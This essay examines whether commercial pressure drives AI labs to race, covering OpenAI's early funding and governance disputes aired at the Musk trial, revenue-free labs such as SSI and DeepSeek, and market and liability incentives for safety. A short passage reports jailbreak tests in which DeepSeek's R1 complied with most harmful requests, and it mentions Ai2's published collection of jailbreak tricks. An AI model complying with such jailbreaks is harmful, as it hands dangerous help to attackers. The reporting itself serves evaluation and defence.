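Sutskever explained that a lab can use computing power to run many experiments at once or to run one big experiment quickly. Until recently, a large cluster had helped only with running many experiments, so a university lab could still compete with Google. New methods then let hundreds of chips work on a single experiment, and the smallest competitive cluster became 10 to 100 times larger. Sutskever also thought that breakthroughs usually came from models that took seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose track of their ideas if they have to wait longer. A lab with slow computers would therefore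 make each discovery late, even if its staff were talented.

In August 2017, an OpenAI system beat a top professional at a one-on-one version of Dota 2, a fantasy battle game, at a competition in Seattle. Altman testified that Musk immediately wanted to find far more capital (O'Brien, 2026, *Could anything but profit steer AI?*). Sutskever told the jury that the win started the discussion about a for-profit company.

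The founders were already discussing a change in their messages about a month earlier. On 13 July Brockman texted that Musk thought a nonprofit might no longer be the right structure, and that he and Sutskever agreed. A week later Brockman proposed that OpenAI remain a research charity until the end of 2017, become a for-profit in 2018 and turn into a government project at an unspecified date. The founders therefore already had a plan when Musk called for the next step on the day of the Dota win, which he described as "the triggering event".

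They needed one because their income was far below their estimates of what they would have to spend.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's income, 2016 | About $13 million |
| OpenAI's income, 2017 | About $33 million |
| Brockman's upper limit for what OpenAI needed in 2018 | $150 million |
| DeepMind's yearly costs, as a Tesla researcher guessed in January 2018 | About $500 million |
| Musk's estimate of what OpenAI needed, December 2018 | Billions of dollars a year |
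| Hardware needed to build AGI, by Sutskever's estimate | Less than $10 billion in total |

OpenAI announced $1 billion in funding commitments at its launch, but it says the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else.

The charity could afford its next step, which was to get the extra chips Sutskever wanted. They would have cost $17 million to $18 million over the first year, or about half of the charity's 2017 income. It couldn't have afforded the steps after that, but a shortage of money wasn't yet slowing the research. In November 2017 Brockman wrote in his journal that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". The founders wanted a new structure mainly because they expected to fall behind later.

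### Musk's bid for control and Brockman's billion

The 2017 talks broke down over control. One proposed split gave Musk 51.2% of the shares and the other three founders about 11% each. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected this to change quickly. Altman testified that Musk had first suggested taking 90%. When the others asked what would happen if Musk died, he said control should perhaps pass to his children, according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the courtroom.

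On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman emailed Musk and Altman about their worries. They had founded OpenAI partly because they feared that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, could create an "AGI dictatorship", and they now realised that their own plan would let Musk become the dictator. They also asked Altman why he cared so much about being chief executive and whether AGI was truly his main motivation.

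Musk, who had supplied roughly half of OpenAI's income that year, replied nine minutes later that he would stop funding it until they committed to staying. OpenAI was a charity with no shareholders, but its biggest donor could still set its pace, and he was the founder most desperate to catch DeepMind.

At the trial, Musk's lawyer read out a question from Brockman's journal: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) dates the entry to 2017. Sherwood News' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman wanted a billion dollars* (2026) gives August 2018, but 2017 is more likely, because Brockman was writing about a chance to "get out from Elon" and Musk had left by August 2018. Brockman, whose stake is now worth almost $30 billion, also asked himself in the entry whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would choose for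 OpenAI.

The journal question shows only that Brockman wanted money. The September email is better evidence because he and Sutskever admitted in it that they had let the idea of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. They said this was why they hadn't challenged Musk on control. So the prospect of profit did affect an important decision at a charity, but that decision was about who would govern the lab. When the founders wrote about speed, they nearly always wrote about Google or DeepMind.

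OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints longer extracts from Brockman's journal. On 6 November 2017 he wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", meaning a public benefit corporation. He then ranked three options: the b-corp with suitable controls, a well-funded nonprofit, and leaving to start something of their own. OpenAI was a defendant and chose the extracts, but the ranking still suggests that Brockman didn't care only about getting rich, since he would then surely have put his own startup ahead of a nonprofit.

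By January 2018 Musk thought OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He wanted to attach it to Tesla, whose car sales could pay for the research. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Tesla, also favoured this. He thought a for-profit OpenAI would probably attract a lot of investment, but that building a product would distract from research and that investors "might exert too much pressure in the wrong directions". The other founders refused to join Tesla, and Musk left the board in February.

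Musk's farewell meeting with the staff went badly. KTVU reports that Josh Achiam, now OpenAI's chief futurist, told the jury that Musk wanted to build AGI very fast because he feared what others would do with it. Achiam told Musk this was reckless, and Musk called him a jackass. Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, later gave Achiam a trophy shaped like a jackass. Brockman remembered Musk saying that catching up mattered most, and that safety served no purpose if the sheep worried about it and "the wolves" didn't.

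Both witnesses own large stakes in OpenAI, and they were recalling a meeting from eight years earlier in a trial where making Musk look bad helped them. But their accounts are consistent with his emails. If the accounts are accurate, the person at OpenAI most eager to race was Musk, a donor acting out of fear, and some of the charity's staff objected.

### A promise to stop competing

OpenAI published a charter two months after Musk left. In the draft that Altman sent Musk a week before publication, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without enough time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two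 years.

Someone with a "better us than them" motive ought to make this promise, since a careful rival's victory would be nearly as good as their own, but a founder who only wanted to be first would have no reason to make it. Brockman had put the idea more bluntly in January, telling Musk that "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". In the same email, though, he called the moral high ground OpenAI's "biggest tool", so he also knew that caution was good for its reputation.

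The clause leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to building AGI. In 2018 DeepMind was the rival most likely to get there first, but the founders associated it with dictatorship, so the promise probably didn't apply to it. The charter also committed OpenAI to staying "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", on the grounds that safety and policy advocacy alone wouldn't be enough, so OpenAI had to keep competing until a trustworthy rival was close to building AGI.

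OpenAI was cautious in releasing GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any text in fairly convincing prose. When it announced the model in February 2019, it released only a small version, saying that people might use the full model to produce fake news, spam or impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after watching for misuse. Some researchers thought the danger was exaggerated and suspected a publicity stunt, and two graduate students released their own copy before OpenAI released the full model.

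The nine-month delay is real evidence of caution, but OpenAI lost no sales by it. The same delay would have been far more expensive for a lab with paying customers. OpenAI delayed only the release, and its staff could keep building the next model, so the episode is weak evidence on whether they were racing. Secrecy can also look like caution. In January 2016, Sutskever had written that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that sharing its work was useful for recruitment in the meantime.

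### From donations to capped profits

After Musk left, Altman had to find the money elsewhere. The founders had already considered raising $10 billion by selling a digital currency, but members of the safety team had concerns and Musk thought the sale would ruin OpenAI's credibility. Brockman had found that the people he approached had some interest in donating and a "very large appetite" for investing.

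By August 2018 Altman had terms for a company that would limit its investors' returns. The term sheet advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation" and warned that the company might never make a profit. Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's money, read it and saw a "plain vanilla for-profit structure" whose investors would obviously care about returns. Altman told Musk that he didn't plan to take any shares because he wasn't doing it for the money. He added that he might want some if OpenAI ended up building something valuable that wasn't AGI.

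Musk sent his best-known email that December, ten months after he left the board. He wrote that OpenAI had a 0% chance of mattering without a dramatic change, and that the work "needs billions per year immediately or forget it". Altman had already been circulating his term sheet for four months, though people sometimes treat the email as the moment OpenAI turned towards profit.

OpenAI announced the new company in March 2019. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, so one who put in $10 million could make up to $1 billion. That is a weak limit on the profit motive, because few investments return that much. The nonprofit's board kept control, and only directors without a financial stake could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI also said it would still merge with a careful rival even if its investors got nothing.

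Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI later that year. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, testified that the company didn't expect to profit from the investment and that most people at Microsoft doubted OpenAI's claims. Microsoft was worried about falling behind Google, so it was in a commercial race of its own.

OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft changed as the sums grew. In 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI cheap computing in exchange for promoting Microsoft's products. Musk said the terms made him feel nauseous, and Microsoft dropped them. In 2019 OpenAI still said it would focus entirely on research, apart perhaps from some licensing, and hoped to put off working out how to make money until it had created safe AGI. By September 2020 Microsoft had an exclusive licence to GPT-3, and OpenAI was offering outside developers access to the model. Altman told Musk that OpenAI couldn't compete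 with DeepMind without many billions of dollars, and that Microsoft seemed the best way to get them "with the least compromise".

### What the trial left open

On 18 May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, including one against Microsoft (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) notes that the jurors answered only the questions about time limits and never decided whether Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust or enriched themselves unjustly. Musk said he would appeal.

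A ruling on those claims wouldn't have settled why OpenAI was in a hurry either, because the legal question was what the founders had promised a donor. O'Brien concludes that how much profit mattered when OpenAI changed its structure is still disputed, but that the cost of computing clearly limited its options.

On one reading of the record, the wish to race came first and the for-profit company was a way to pay for it. The dates support this. Musk was demanding urgency in February 2016, more than a year before the founders began planning to turn OpenAI into a for-profit. At that time, Sutskever still thought that ideas mattered more than computers.

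The other reading is that frontier AI costs so much that any lab will end up needing investors, whatever its founders want. Musk's lawyer challenged this at the trial by pointing out that Stanford had raised more than $3 billion in donations in a single year. But Stanford has many grateful graduates, and OpenAI was asking for money to build something most people thought was decades away. Musk himself had warned Brockman in 2017, probably correctly, that donors would "run to the hills" when they heard the figure of $10 billion.

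Yet OpenAI needed $10 billion only because it insisted on being at the frontier of AI. It could have spent $33 million a year studying the safety of other people's models, but OpenAI rejected that course in its charter. The cost of computing explains why a charity that wanted to lead had to bring in investors, and it may explain much of the company's later haste, but it doesn't explain why the charity wanted to lead.

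Supporters of non-commercial control can fairly reply that OpenAI was racing against a company. Google's profits paid for DeepMind's lead, and without them OpenAI, then a small charity, might have felt no need to rush. But OpenAI's founders wrote very little about Google's profits. They feared what Hassabis might do with AGI, and would probably have been just as frightened if he had been running a government laboratory.

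## Labs with little or no revenue

OpenAI's years as a charity are a single case, from a time when its systems could do little harm. Several newer labs have billions of dollars and nothing to sell, and they hope to build far more capable AI. If the need for sales makes labs rush, we would expect these labs to develop AI more slowly and test it more thoroughly than OpenAI or Anthropic do.

The labs differ in who, if anyone, expects a financial return. Safe Superintelligence has outside investors who expect one eventually. Until June 2026, DeepSeek answered only to its founder and his hedge fund. Nobody expects a financial return from the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, or from the Swiss public institutions that built Apertus.

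### Safe Superintelligence's promise

Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024, a month after Sutskever left OpenAI. They planned to sell nothing until they had built superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. SSI says on its website that its business model keeps safety and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". Sutskever said that by "safe" he meant something like nuclear safety, as opposed to the content moderation that internet companies call "trust and safety" (GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*).

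In the same statement, SSI says it will advance capabilities "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead". It doesn't explain how to measure whether safety is ahead, so outsiders can't check. Fortune (2024) described SSI from the start as a commercial enterprise. SSI's promise covers only short-term pressure, and its investors can still hope for an enormous profit later.

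Investors have paid a lot for that hope. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*, an analysis by a forecasting company, lists a first round of $1 billion in September 2024, which valued SSI at $5 billion. Seven months later, investors put in another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, though SSI had released nothing between the two rounds. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and Google's parent, Alphabet, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). Alphabet therefore gains a little if SSI beats Google DeepMind, and in the race models this gives Alphabet a reason to hurry slightly less.

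While SSI was raising money at the $32 billion valuation, Meta offered to buy it. Sutskever refused, and Gross, then chief executive, left for Meta. The refusal suggests Sutskever isn't mainly after quick money. But he may have expected SSI to be worth much more later, and he would have lost control of the research by selling.

### From a straight shot to "maybe"

In November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence. "Maybe," he said. He still saw a lot of merit in staying out of the market, because labs that sell products have to join a "rat race" that forces them to make difficult trade-offs. But he said SSI might change its plan because superintelligence might take a long time, and because he thought there was great value in having powerful AI out in the world. He expected it to take 5 to 20 years to develop an AI that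 learns as well as a person and then becomes superhuman.

Sutskever had also come to think it more important to release AI in steps, because even most people who work on AI can't imagine how powerful it will become until they see it. He said that any plan, even the straight shot, would involve a gradual release, and that the only question was what to release first.

Patel gave another reason for releasing early. Engineers made aeroplanes and the Linux operating system safer mainly by watching them fail in use and fixing the faults. If AI is similar, a lab that stays out of the market has one less reason to rush but also loses one of the best ways to find its mistakes.

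Sutskever doesn't seem to have changed his mind because of money. When Patel asked how SSI would make any, he said it was focusing on research and the answer would reveal itself. A founder who expected to need customers soon would probably have had a better answer. But one of his two reasons was practical and has a financial side, since few investors would pay for 20 years of research without seeing anything.

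In the same interview, Sutskever declined to explain some of his ideas about how AI should learn, saying that in today's world "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely." He seemed to be guarding them from competitors, though a researcher who feared misuse would also keep quiet. He predicted that the other labs' current methods would go some distance and then peter out. Anyone who believes this has less reason to race those labs, whether or not they have products to sell.

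### Ten times the computing power

In July 2026 Nvidia made what it called a substantial investment in SSI (NVIDIA, 2026). It didn't disclose the sum, but Bloomberg reported $5 billion, according to Verdict. Nvidia also gave SSI access to its newest systems, which would increase SSI's computing power tenfold. SSI said it would reach that level within 12 months, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026).

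This is fast, but it isn't necessarily racing. Sutskever said that SSI had research worth scaling up, and a lab with no rivals might also buy a bigger computer once its small experiments worked. SSI had waited two years before buying one. In November 2025 Sutskever had told Patel that SSI already had enough computing power to test its ideas because it didn't have to use any to serve customers. But SSI hasn't published a plan for testing whatever it trains on the new machines, and a lab that puts safety first could easily have announced one along with the machines.

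The deal also shows how commercial pressure can reach a lab that sells nothing. Nvidia makes money when labs buy its chips, and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) predicts that SSI will repay the investment by buying Nvidia's processors. Nvidia therefore benefits if SSI trains larger models sooner, even if SSI has no customers.

Globes also reported in August that some of SSI's investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides is one of them, had said that SSI would launch its first model that month, but it did not. More rumours circulated in October, and again no launch followed. By 26 November, according to FutureSearch (2026), SSI had gone 29 months without releasing a model, product, research paper or demonstration. Its updates covered only funding, leadership changes and computing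 deals. FutureSearch gives it a 3% chance of releasing or announcing anything in 2026, and a 40% chance of staying silent until the end of 2028.

Missing a date that SSI never announced is not good evidence that it is being cautious. Baker may have been wrong, or the model may not work yet. SSI may also have finished a model in August and be holding it back for three months of tests, but outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because SSI would be silent in each case.

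SSI may not be able to ignore money for much longer. It has raised about $8 billion and has only about 50 staff. Patel cited estimates that OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, and at that rate $8 billion would last about a year and a half. Sutskever thinks SSI needs much less, because the big labs split their research between many products. Even so, FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* gives a median forecast that SSI will have raised $12.5 billion by the end of 2028. To raise the additional $4.5 billion, SSI might have to show investors some results.

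### Other well-funded labs without products

New labs led by researchers have raised more than $40 billion since 2024, according to two investors, Rosenberg and Kotite. Some of those labs already sell something, but Ineffable Intelligence and AMI Labs don't.

David Silver, who led work at DeepMind on training AI through trial and error, founded Ineffable in late 2025. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5.1 billion, and by October it had released no models, products or papers, according to FutureSearch. The British government's Sovereign AI fund owns a stake alongside Sequoia, Nvidia and Google. A public investor could ask for safety conditions without nationalising anything, but it is unclear whether the government did.

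Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, started AMI Labs at about the same time and raised $1.03 billion in March. AMI hadn't released a model by October either. LeCun thinks language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, won't lead to human-level AI, so AMI is trying another approach.

Neither lab has hurried to launch anything, but both are about a year old and may have nothing ready. Their founders also reject the leading labs' methods, so they may not see themselves as being in the same race. FutureSearch's median forecast for reaching the frontier is April 2031 for SSI, October 2036 for Ineffable and June 2039 for AMI.

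FutureSearch argues that anyone who puts billions into new labs with little or no revenue must expect AI to progress slowly, since otherwise OpenAI or Anthropic would win before these labs could compete. Investors can have other reasons, such as hoping that a larger company will buy the lab. But if the argument is even partly right, labs without products attract unusually patient investors. Any lack of urgency at these labs could come from a belief that there is plenty of time, and it might disappear if a rival made a breakthrough.

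A lab with no revenue can still be under pressure to earn it. Reflection AI, for example, has raised about $4.6 billion and rents computers from SpaceX for $150 million a month, under a lease that either side can end with 90 days' notice. That funding would cover about two and a half years of rent, with nothing left to pay its roughly 230 staff. Reflection's first model, released in October 2026, scored 30 on a widely used index of AI ability, while the fifth-best model scored 54.

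Thinking Machines, which former OpenAI executive Mira Murati founded, has chosen to sell products while it works towards the frontier. Its models score about 25 on the same index. Nvidia has invested in this company too, and plans to supply it with at least a gigawatt of computing systems, starting in early 2027. Nvidia gains from faster training whether or not the lab has customers.

### DeepSeek before and after outside investors

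DeepSeek is the clearest counterexample to the idea that labs hurry because they need sales. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer. The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* reports revenue of about $70.7 million for the first seven months of 2026, roughly ten times as much as in all of 2025. That implies 2025 revenue of about $7 million, roughly what Anthropic now brings in every hour.

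Yet in January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best at the time. It had released V3, the model R1 was built on, less than four weeks earlier, and it released several improved versions before the end of the year. Anyone could download these models for free. A company that urgently needed income would be unlikely to give away its main product.

Money may still have mattered. Liang owned the company and may have expected it to become valuable, and a famous free model is good advertising. The quick series of releases also doesn't prove that he would have gone more slowly without rivals. But DeepSeek kept up a pace that made much richer companies look slow, even though it had almost no sales and no outside investors waiting for a return.

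DeepSeek raised outside money for the first time in June 2026. Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that the round came to about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), of which Liang, the founder, supplied about 20 billion yuan himself. Liang told the investors that DeepSeek was interested only in making its models more intelligent.

*消息称DeepSeek已完成其首轮外部融资，筹集超500亿元* (杨, 2026) reports that the terms of DeepSeek's first outside funding round gave investors very little power. Most of them have no votes, can't sell for five years, and hold their stakes through a partnership that Liang manages. China's national AI fund, which invested just 1 billion yuan, was the only outside investor to get voting rights. DeepSeek needed the money because computers had become more expensive and rivals were bidding for its researchers. OpenAI's founders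 had turned to investors for much the same reason.

By September, DeepSeek's sales had reached a rate of $1 billion a year, helped by a price rise, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*. That is about $83 million a month, more than it had earned from January to July combined. Estimates of its second funding round kept growing, from $12 billion or more in October (Peng, *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*, 2026) to 105.5 billion yuan, or more than $15 billion, in November (钛媒体, *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？*). Company records show 31 new partners in the vehicle for that round, including Tencent and China Mobile (每日经济新闻, *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, 2026).

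DeepSeek had a poor safety record in its years without outside money. In December 2024 it joined 16 other Chinese companies in signing voluntary commitments that included testing models for dangers. A month later it released R1 with a paper that had no proper safety evaluation. Researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania then tried 50 harmful requests worded to get around R1's safeguards, and the model refused none of them. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested a later version using a common technique for getting around safeguards. The model complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the same test.

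The American government has an interest in making a Chinese rival look unsafe, but the Cisco result supports the same conclusion. DeepSeek's researchers did publish safety results for R1 in *Nature* that September, nearly eight months after the model's release. They rated it moderately safe, about level with GPT-4o, and safer with DeepSeek's own filters, which people who download the weights don't get.

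DeepSeek was under almost no revenue pressure, yet it released R1, a powerful model that nobody could withdraw, with safeguards that outsiders defeated within days. The weak safeguards don't prove that DeepSeek cut corners, since it may have run the tests it promised before the release and kept the results private. But the release still counts heavily against the idea that labs will test well once they don't need sales.

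DeepSeek now offers a rare chance to compare the same lab, under the same founder, with and without large sales. If selling shortens tests, its 2027 models should get less testing than its 2025 models did. Nobody can make that comparison unless DeepSeek starts publishing how long its tests take.

### Charities and public bodies

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in 2014. Since 2024 it has released its Olmo language models with the data and code behind them, so that other researchers can study how a model learns. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised it $152 million over five years for open models, less than a fiftieth of what SSI has raised.

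Ai2 has published a good deal of safety work for its size. In 2024 it released WildGuard, a free tool that detects harmful requests and checks whether a model refused them. It also published a large collection of tricks people use to get around safeguards, which a company might have kept private to protect its own products.

Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released the language model Apertus in September 2025. They published how they trained it, honoured website owners' requests not to use their text, and used a training method that makes the model less likely to repeat long passages from its training data. These precautions do more to protect authors and privacy than to prevent harm from a dangerous model, which is reasonable because Apertus wasn't capable enough to be very dangerous.

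Both projects show that people will build and document models carefully without making a profit, but neither team had to choose between running a safety test and being first. Ai2's researchers compete for credit with other makers of open models, but they lose much less by coming second to a similar project than OpenAI's founders thought they would lose if DeepMind won.

| Lab | Who pays | Releases | Published safety work |
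|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Investors, about $8 billion | None in 29 months | None |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Investors and a British state fund, $1.1 billion | None by October 2026 | None |
| AMI Labs | Investors, $1.03 billion | No model by October 2026 | No released model to report on |
| DeepSeek, until June 2026 | Its founder's hedge fund | Frequent, with free weights | Results for R1, eight months late |
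| Ai2 | Donations and grants | Olmo models since 2024 | Safety tools and test data |
| Apertus | Swiss public money | First models in September 2025 | Report on data, privacy and memorised text |

### What spoils the comparison

The biggest problem is that no lab in the table is both at the frontier and without people who want a financial return. SSI, Ineffable and AMI have investors, and DeepSeek had an owner. Ai2 and the Swiss institutions have neither, but they aren't close to the frontier. The cases therefore can't be used to test whether non-commercial control would prevent haste.

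Founders also choose whether their labs depend on revenue. According to Globes, Sutskever wanted to hold back OpenAI's models for safety. He then designed a company, SSI, that wouldn't have to sell anything. If SSI turns out to be careful, he might have been just as careful at a company with customers. At DeepSeek, Liang's habit of giving models away could explain both the tiny revenue and the weak safeguards, since a lab can't filter requests to models running on other people's computers.

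Secrecy hides much more about some labs than others. Reporters learned about OpenAI's short tests from the people who ran them. SSI has a tiny staff and has launched nothing, so the public record doesn't show whether it skips precautions or spends heavily on them.

Small labs may test less because they lack the money or staff to do more. The cybersecurity test that a client wanted from EquiStamp would cost $1 million to $2 million, while Ai2's grant comes to about $30 million a year. SSI could easily pay for such a test but might not have the people. If the test required ten people, that would be a fifth of SSI's staff.

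There are also very few cases. If half of all labs cut corners, whether or not they need sales, three labs without sales would all have clean records by chance one time in eight. A fourth clean lab would make the coincidence less likely, but these labs share investors, suppliers and former employers, so they aren't really independent.

### Racing without sales

These cases are still enough to reject the simplest commercial view, that labs hurry because they need income now. OpenAI hurried when it was a charity, and DeepSeek released models very quickly when it earned about $7 million a year. SSI plans to increase its computing power tenfold in a year without any sales, although competition with rivals may not be the reason.

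The need for sales seems to affect when labs make their work public. SSI can stay silent for 29 months because it has no customers waiting, whereas just two flat months made it harder for OpenAI to raise money. SSI's silence would also hide any haste in training or internal use.

There is much less evidence on corner-cutting. Neither SSI nor DeepSeek was among the twelve companies with published safety frameworks that METR compared in December 2025, so outsiders have few specific promises to hold them to. SSI's record doesn't show whether it has cut corners. DeepSeek's record suggests that a lab can neglect safety without needing the money, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek acted against its own judgement.

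SSI could change that with little effort. Before it trains a model on Nvidia's new machines, it could name the tests the model has to pass and let an outside group such as METR observe the testing. SSI's secrecy about its research wouldn't prevent this, since it has already let Nvidia look at that research to raise money.

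## Whether markets reward safety

Commercial pressure could make a lab more careful as well as more hurried, because customers may leave a supplier whose products fail. If so, taking the profit out of AI would remove an incentive for safety along with one for haste.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield made an early version of this argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), when all three worked at OpenAI. A company has a financial reason to make its product safer if buyers can tell how safe it is and will pay more for safety. Unsafe products can also damage a company's reputation and bring lawsuits or stricter regulation. Askell and colleagues think all these incentives apply to AI companies, but less strongly than in most industries, and that competition weakens them further by making speed more valuable. They think drug companies avoid a similar race mainly because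 regulation, liability and customers have together raised the minimum standard.

They also treat companies as if they cared only about profit, and call this a worst case because they assume other motives will rarely push against safety. That assumption is doubtful for AI, since Musk's fear of DeepMind and Andreessen's belief that delay causes deaths are both reasons to hurry that don't depend on profit.

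### Business customers and the safety they can see

Reducing some kinds of error makes an AI product both safer and better. A bank that uses AI to answer its customers, for example, doesn't want it to invent the bank's policies. Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that such errors slow the adoption of AI in high-stakes work such as finance. Trout concludes that labs undoubtedly work hard on the problem, because solving it would give a lab a large advantage.

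*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models who would pay for this kind of safety when one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency faces fines or a damaged reputation. The provider doesn't bear these losses directly, but it can charge more for a model that causes fewer accidents.

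The provider moves first and decides how much safety training to give the model. The agencies then bargain with it over fees, add safety training of their own and compete for customers. If an agency's model has had x units of safety training in total, accidents add b/x^β to the cost of each sale, where b is the size of the problem and β is how quickly training reduces it. The agency's best choice is

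x = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)),

where λ is the price of a unit and A is how much profit the agency loses when its costs rise.

When an agency cuts its costs, part of its gain comes from taking sales from rivals, which doesn't benefit the industry as a whole. A is therefore larger for a single agency than for the industry. Under Tsoy's formulas, it is larger by a factor of (2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ), where m is the number of agencies and γ is the similarity of their products (0 if unrelated, 1 if identical). For ten agencies and a similarity of 0.5, the factor is 4.

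Suppose β = 1, a unit of training costs $1 million, and accidents cost an agency $400 million divided by x. If every agency has 10 units, one that doubles to 20 spends another $10 million and gains $20 million, mostly at its rivals' expense. If all ten agencies double, each spends another $10 million but gains only $5 million. Together they would make more money by staying at 10, but each does best by going to 20, so competition doubles the amount of safety training.

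The provider has the opposite problem. Its training fits each agency's needs less well but helps all ten. Say 4 units of training from the provider replace 2 units at every agency, and 25 units replace 5. Going from 4 to 25 would cost the provider $21 million and save the agencies $30 million in total. If the provider can recover only 40% of those savings through fees, it gets back $12 million, which is less than the added cost, so it stops at 4.

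In this example the agencies make up the difference, and their chatbots end up just as safe at a higher total cost. They do so only because accidents cost them money, so nobody in the model would have the same reason to prevent harm to outsiders who can't make an agency pay. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that more training data can reduce. The result also doesn't mean that the agencies spend too much from the public's point of view, because the industry's profit excludes harm that customers bear themselves.

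### Reputation and the race to the top

Anthropic thinks competition can improve safety across the whole industry. One of the company's values, according to its *Making AI systems you can rely on*, is a "race to the top" in which developers have to compete to build the safest and most secure systems. The document describes reliable systems as a collective responsibility and adds, "and the market agrees". In Time's *Inside Anthropic*, Dario Amodei argues that Anthropic can start such a race by the way it competes.

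In Amodei's account, recruits push their former employers to copy Anthropic, which doesn't require pressure from customers. In the commercial version, Anthropic shows that a careful lab can also sell a leading model, some buyers come to expect the same precautions from other labs, and rivals adopt them to keep those buyers. This could work even if no rival cared about safety.

Safety frameworks are the usual example of a race to the top, since a dozen companies had published one by the end of 2025. But *Don't rely on a race to the top* points out that Meta's came 17 months after Anthropic's, which is a long time in this industry. The essay also argues for minimum rules, though it acknowledges that Anthropic hasn't claimed the race would be enough by itself. *Two Anthropics*, a commentary on the company's business, adds that similar frameworks don't prove Anthropic caused other labs to adopt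 them, because the labs also faced the same pressure from regulators.

Frameworks are also unusually easy to copy. Customers can see whether a lab has published one, but can't easily tell whether the lab follows it when a launch is late. Competition for reputation could therefore lead labs to write better frameworks much sooner than it leads them to run longer tests.

Labs also partly share a reputation, which weakens it as an incentive for safety. Trout compares a possible AI disaster to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and expects the reputational damage to spread to the whole industry. A careless lab would then bear only part of the commercial cost of its own accident, and a careful lab could lose customers over another lab's accident.

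### Liability and insurance

Courts and regulators can make a lab pay for harm that its customers never notice. In September 2026, US Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A duty of care generally requires reasonable precautions, so a lab that skipped a standard test would be easier to hold responsible. But the draft would also override state AI laws, which could reduce labs' liability in states with stricter rules.

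Tsoy finds that the amount of liability matters more than who bears it. If a regulator moves existing liability from the agencies to the provider, the provider raises its fees to cover the cost and everyone invests as much in safety as before. Adding new liability increases investment if safety training can prevent most accidents. If it can't, the extra cost mainly reduces profits, which reduces the reward for investing.

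Liability does little to deter a company that can't pay. Trout considers a $20 billion bill, roughly the most insurance any company can buy. Based on 2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily have paid it, while many smaller AI companies would have gone bankrupt and left victims only partly compensated. OpenAI and Anthropic might have survived by raising more money. Both now have more than $100 billion available, so they could probably pay $20 billion, but an accident that caused $1 trillion in damage would still bankrupt either of them.

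Compulsory insurance could help by turning a possible future loss into a yearly bill. If a lab has a 1% chance each year of causing a $20 billion accident, a fair premium is $200 million. A precaution that halves the risk would save the lab $100 million a year, starting at the next renewal. That is an incentive, but a small one for a lab the size of Anthropic. In the earlier illustration, Anthropic lost about $130 million in revenue from a one-week delay.

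Trout accepts that fair premiums alone wouldn't change the trade-off between speed and safety that competing labs face. Insurers would have to do more, such as refusing cover to labs that skip certain precautions, inspecting labs, or paying for safety research. Insurers have less reason than labs to cut corners, because an insurer that covers several labs doesn't care which of them wins. Car insurers already jointly fund an institute that publishes crash ratings.

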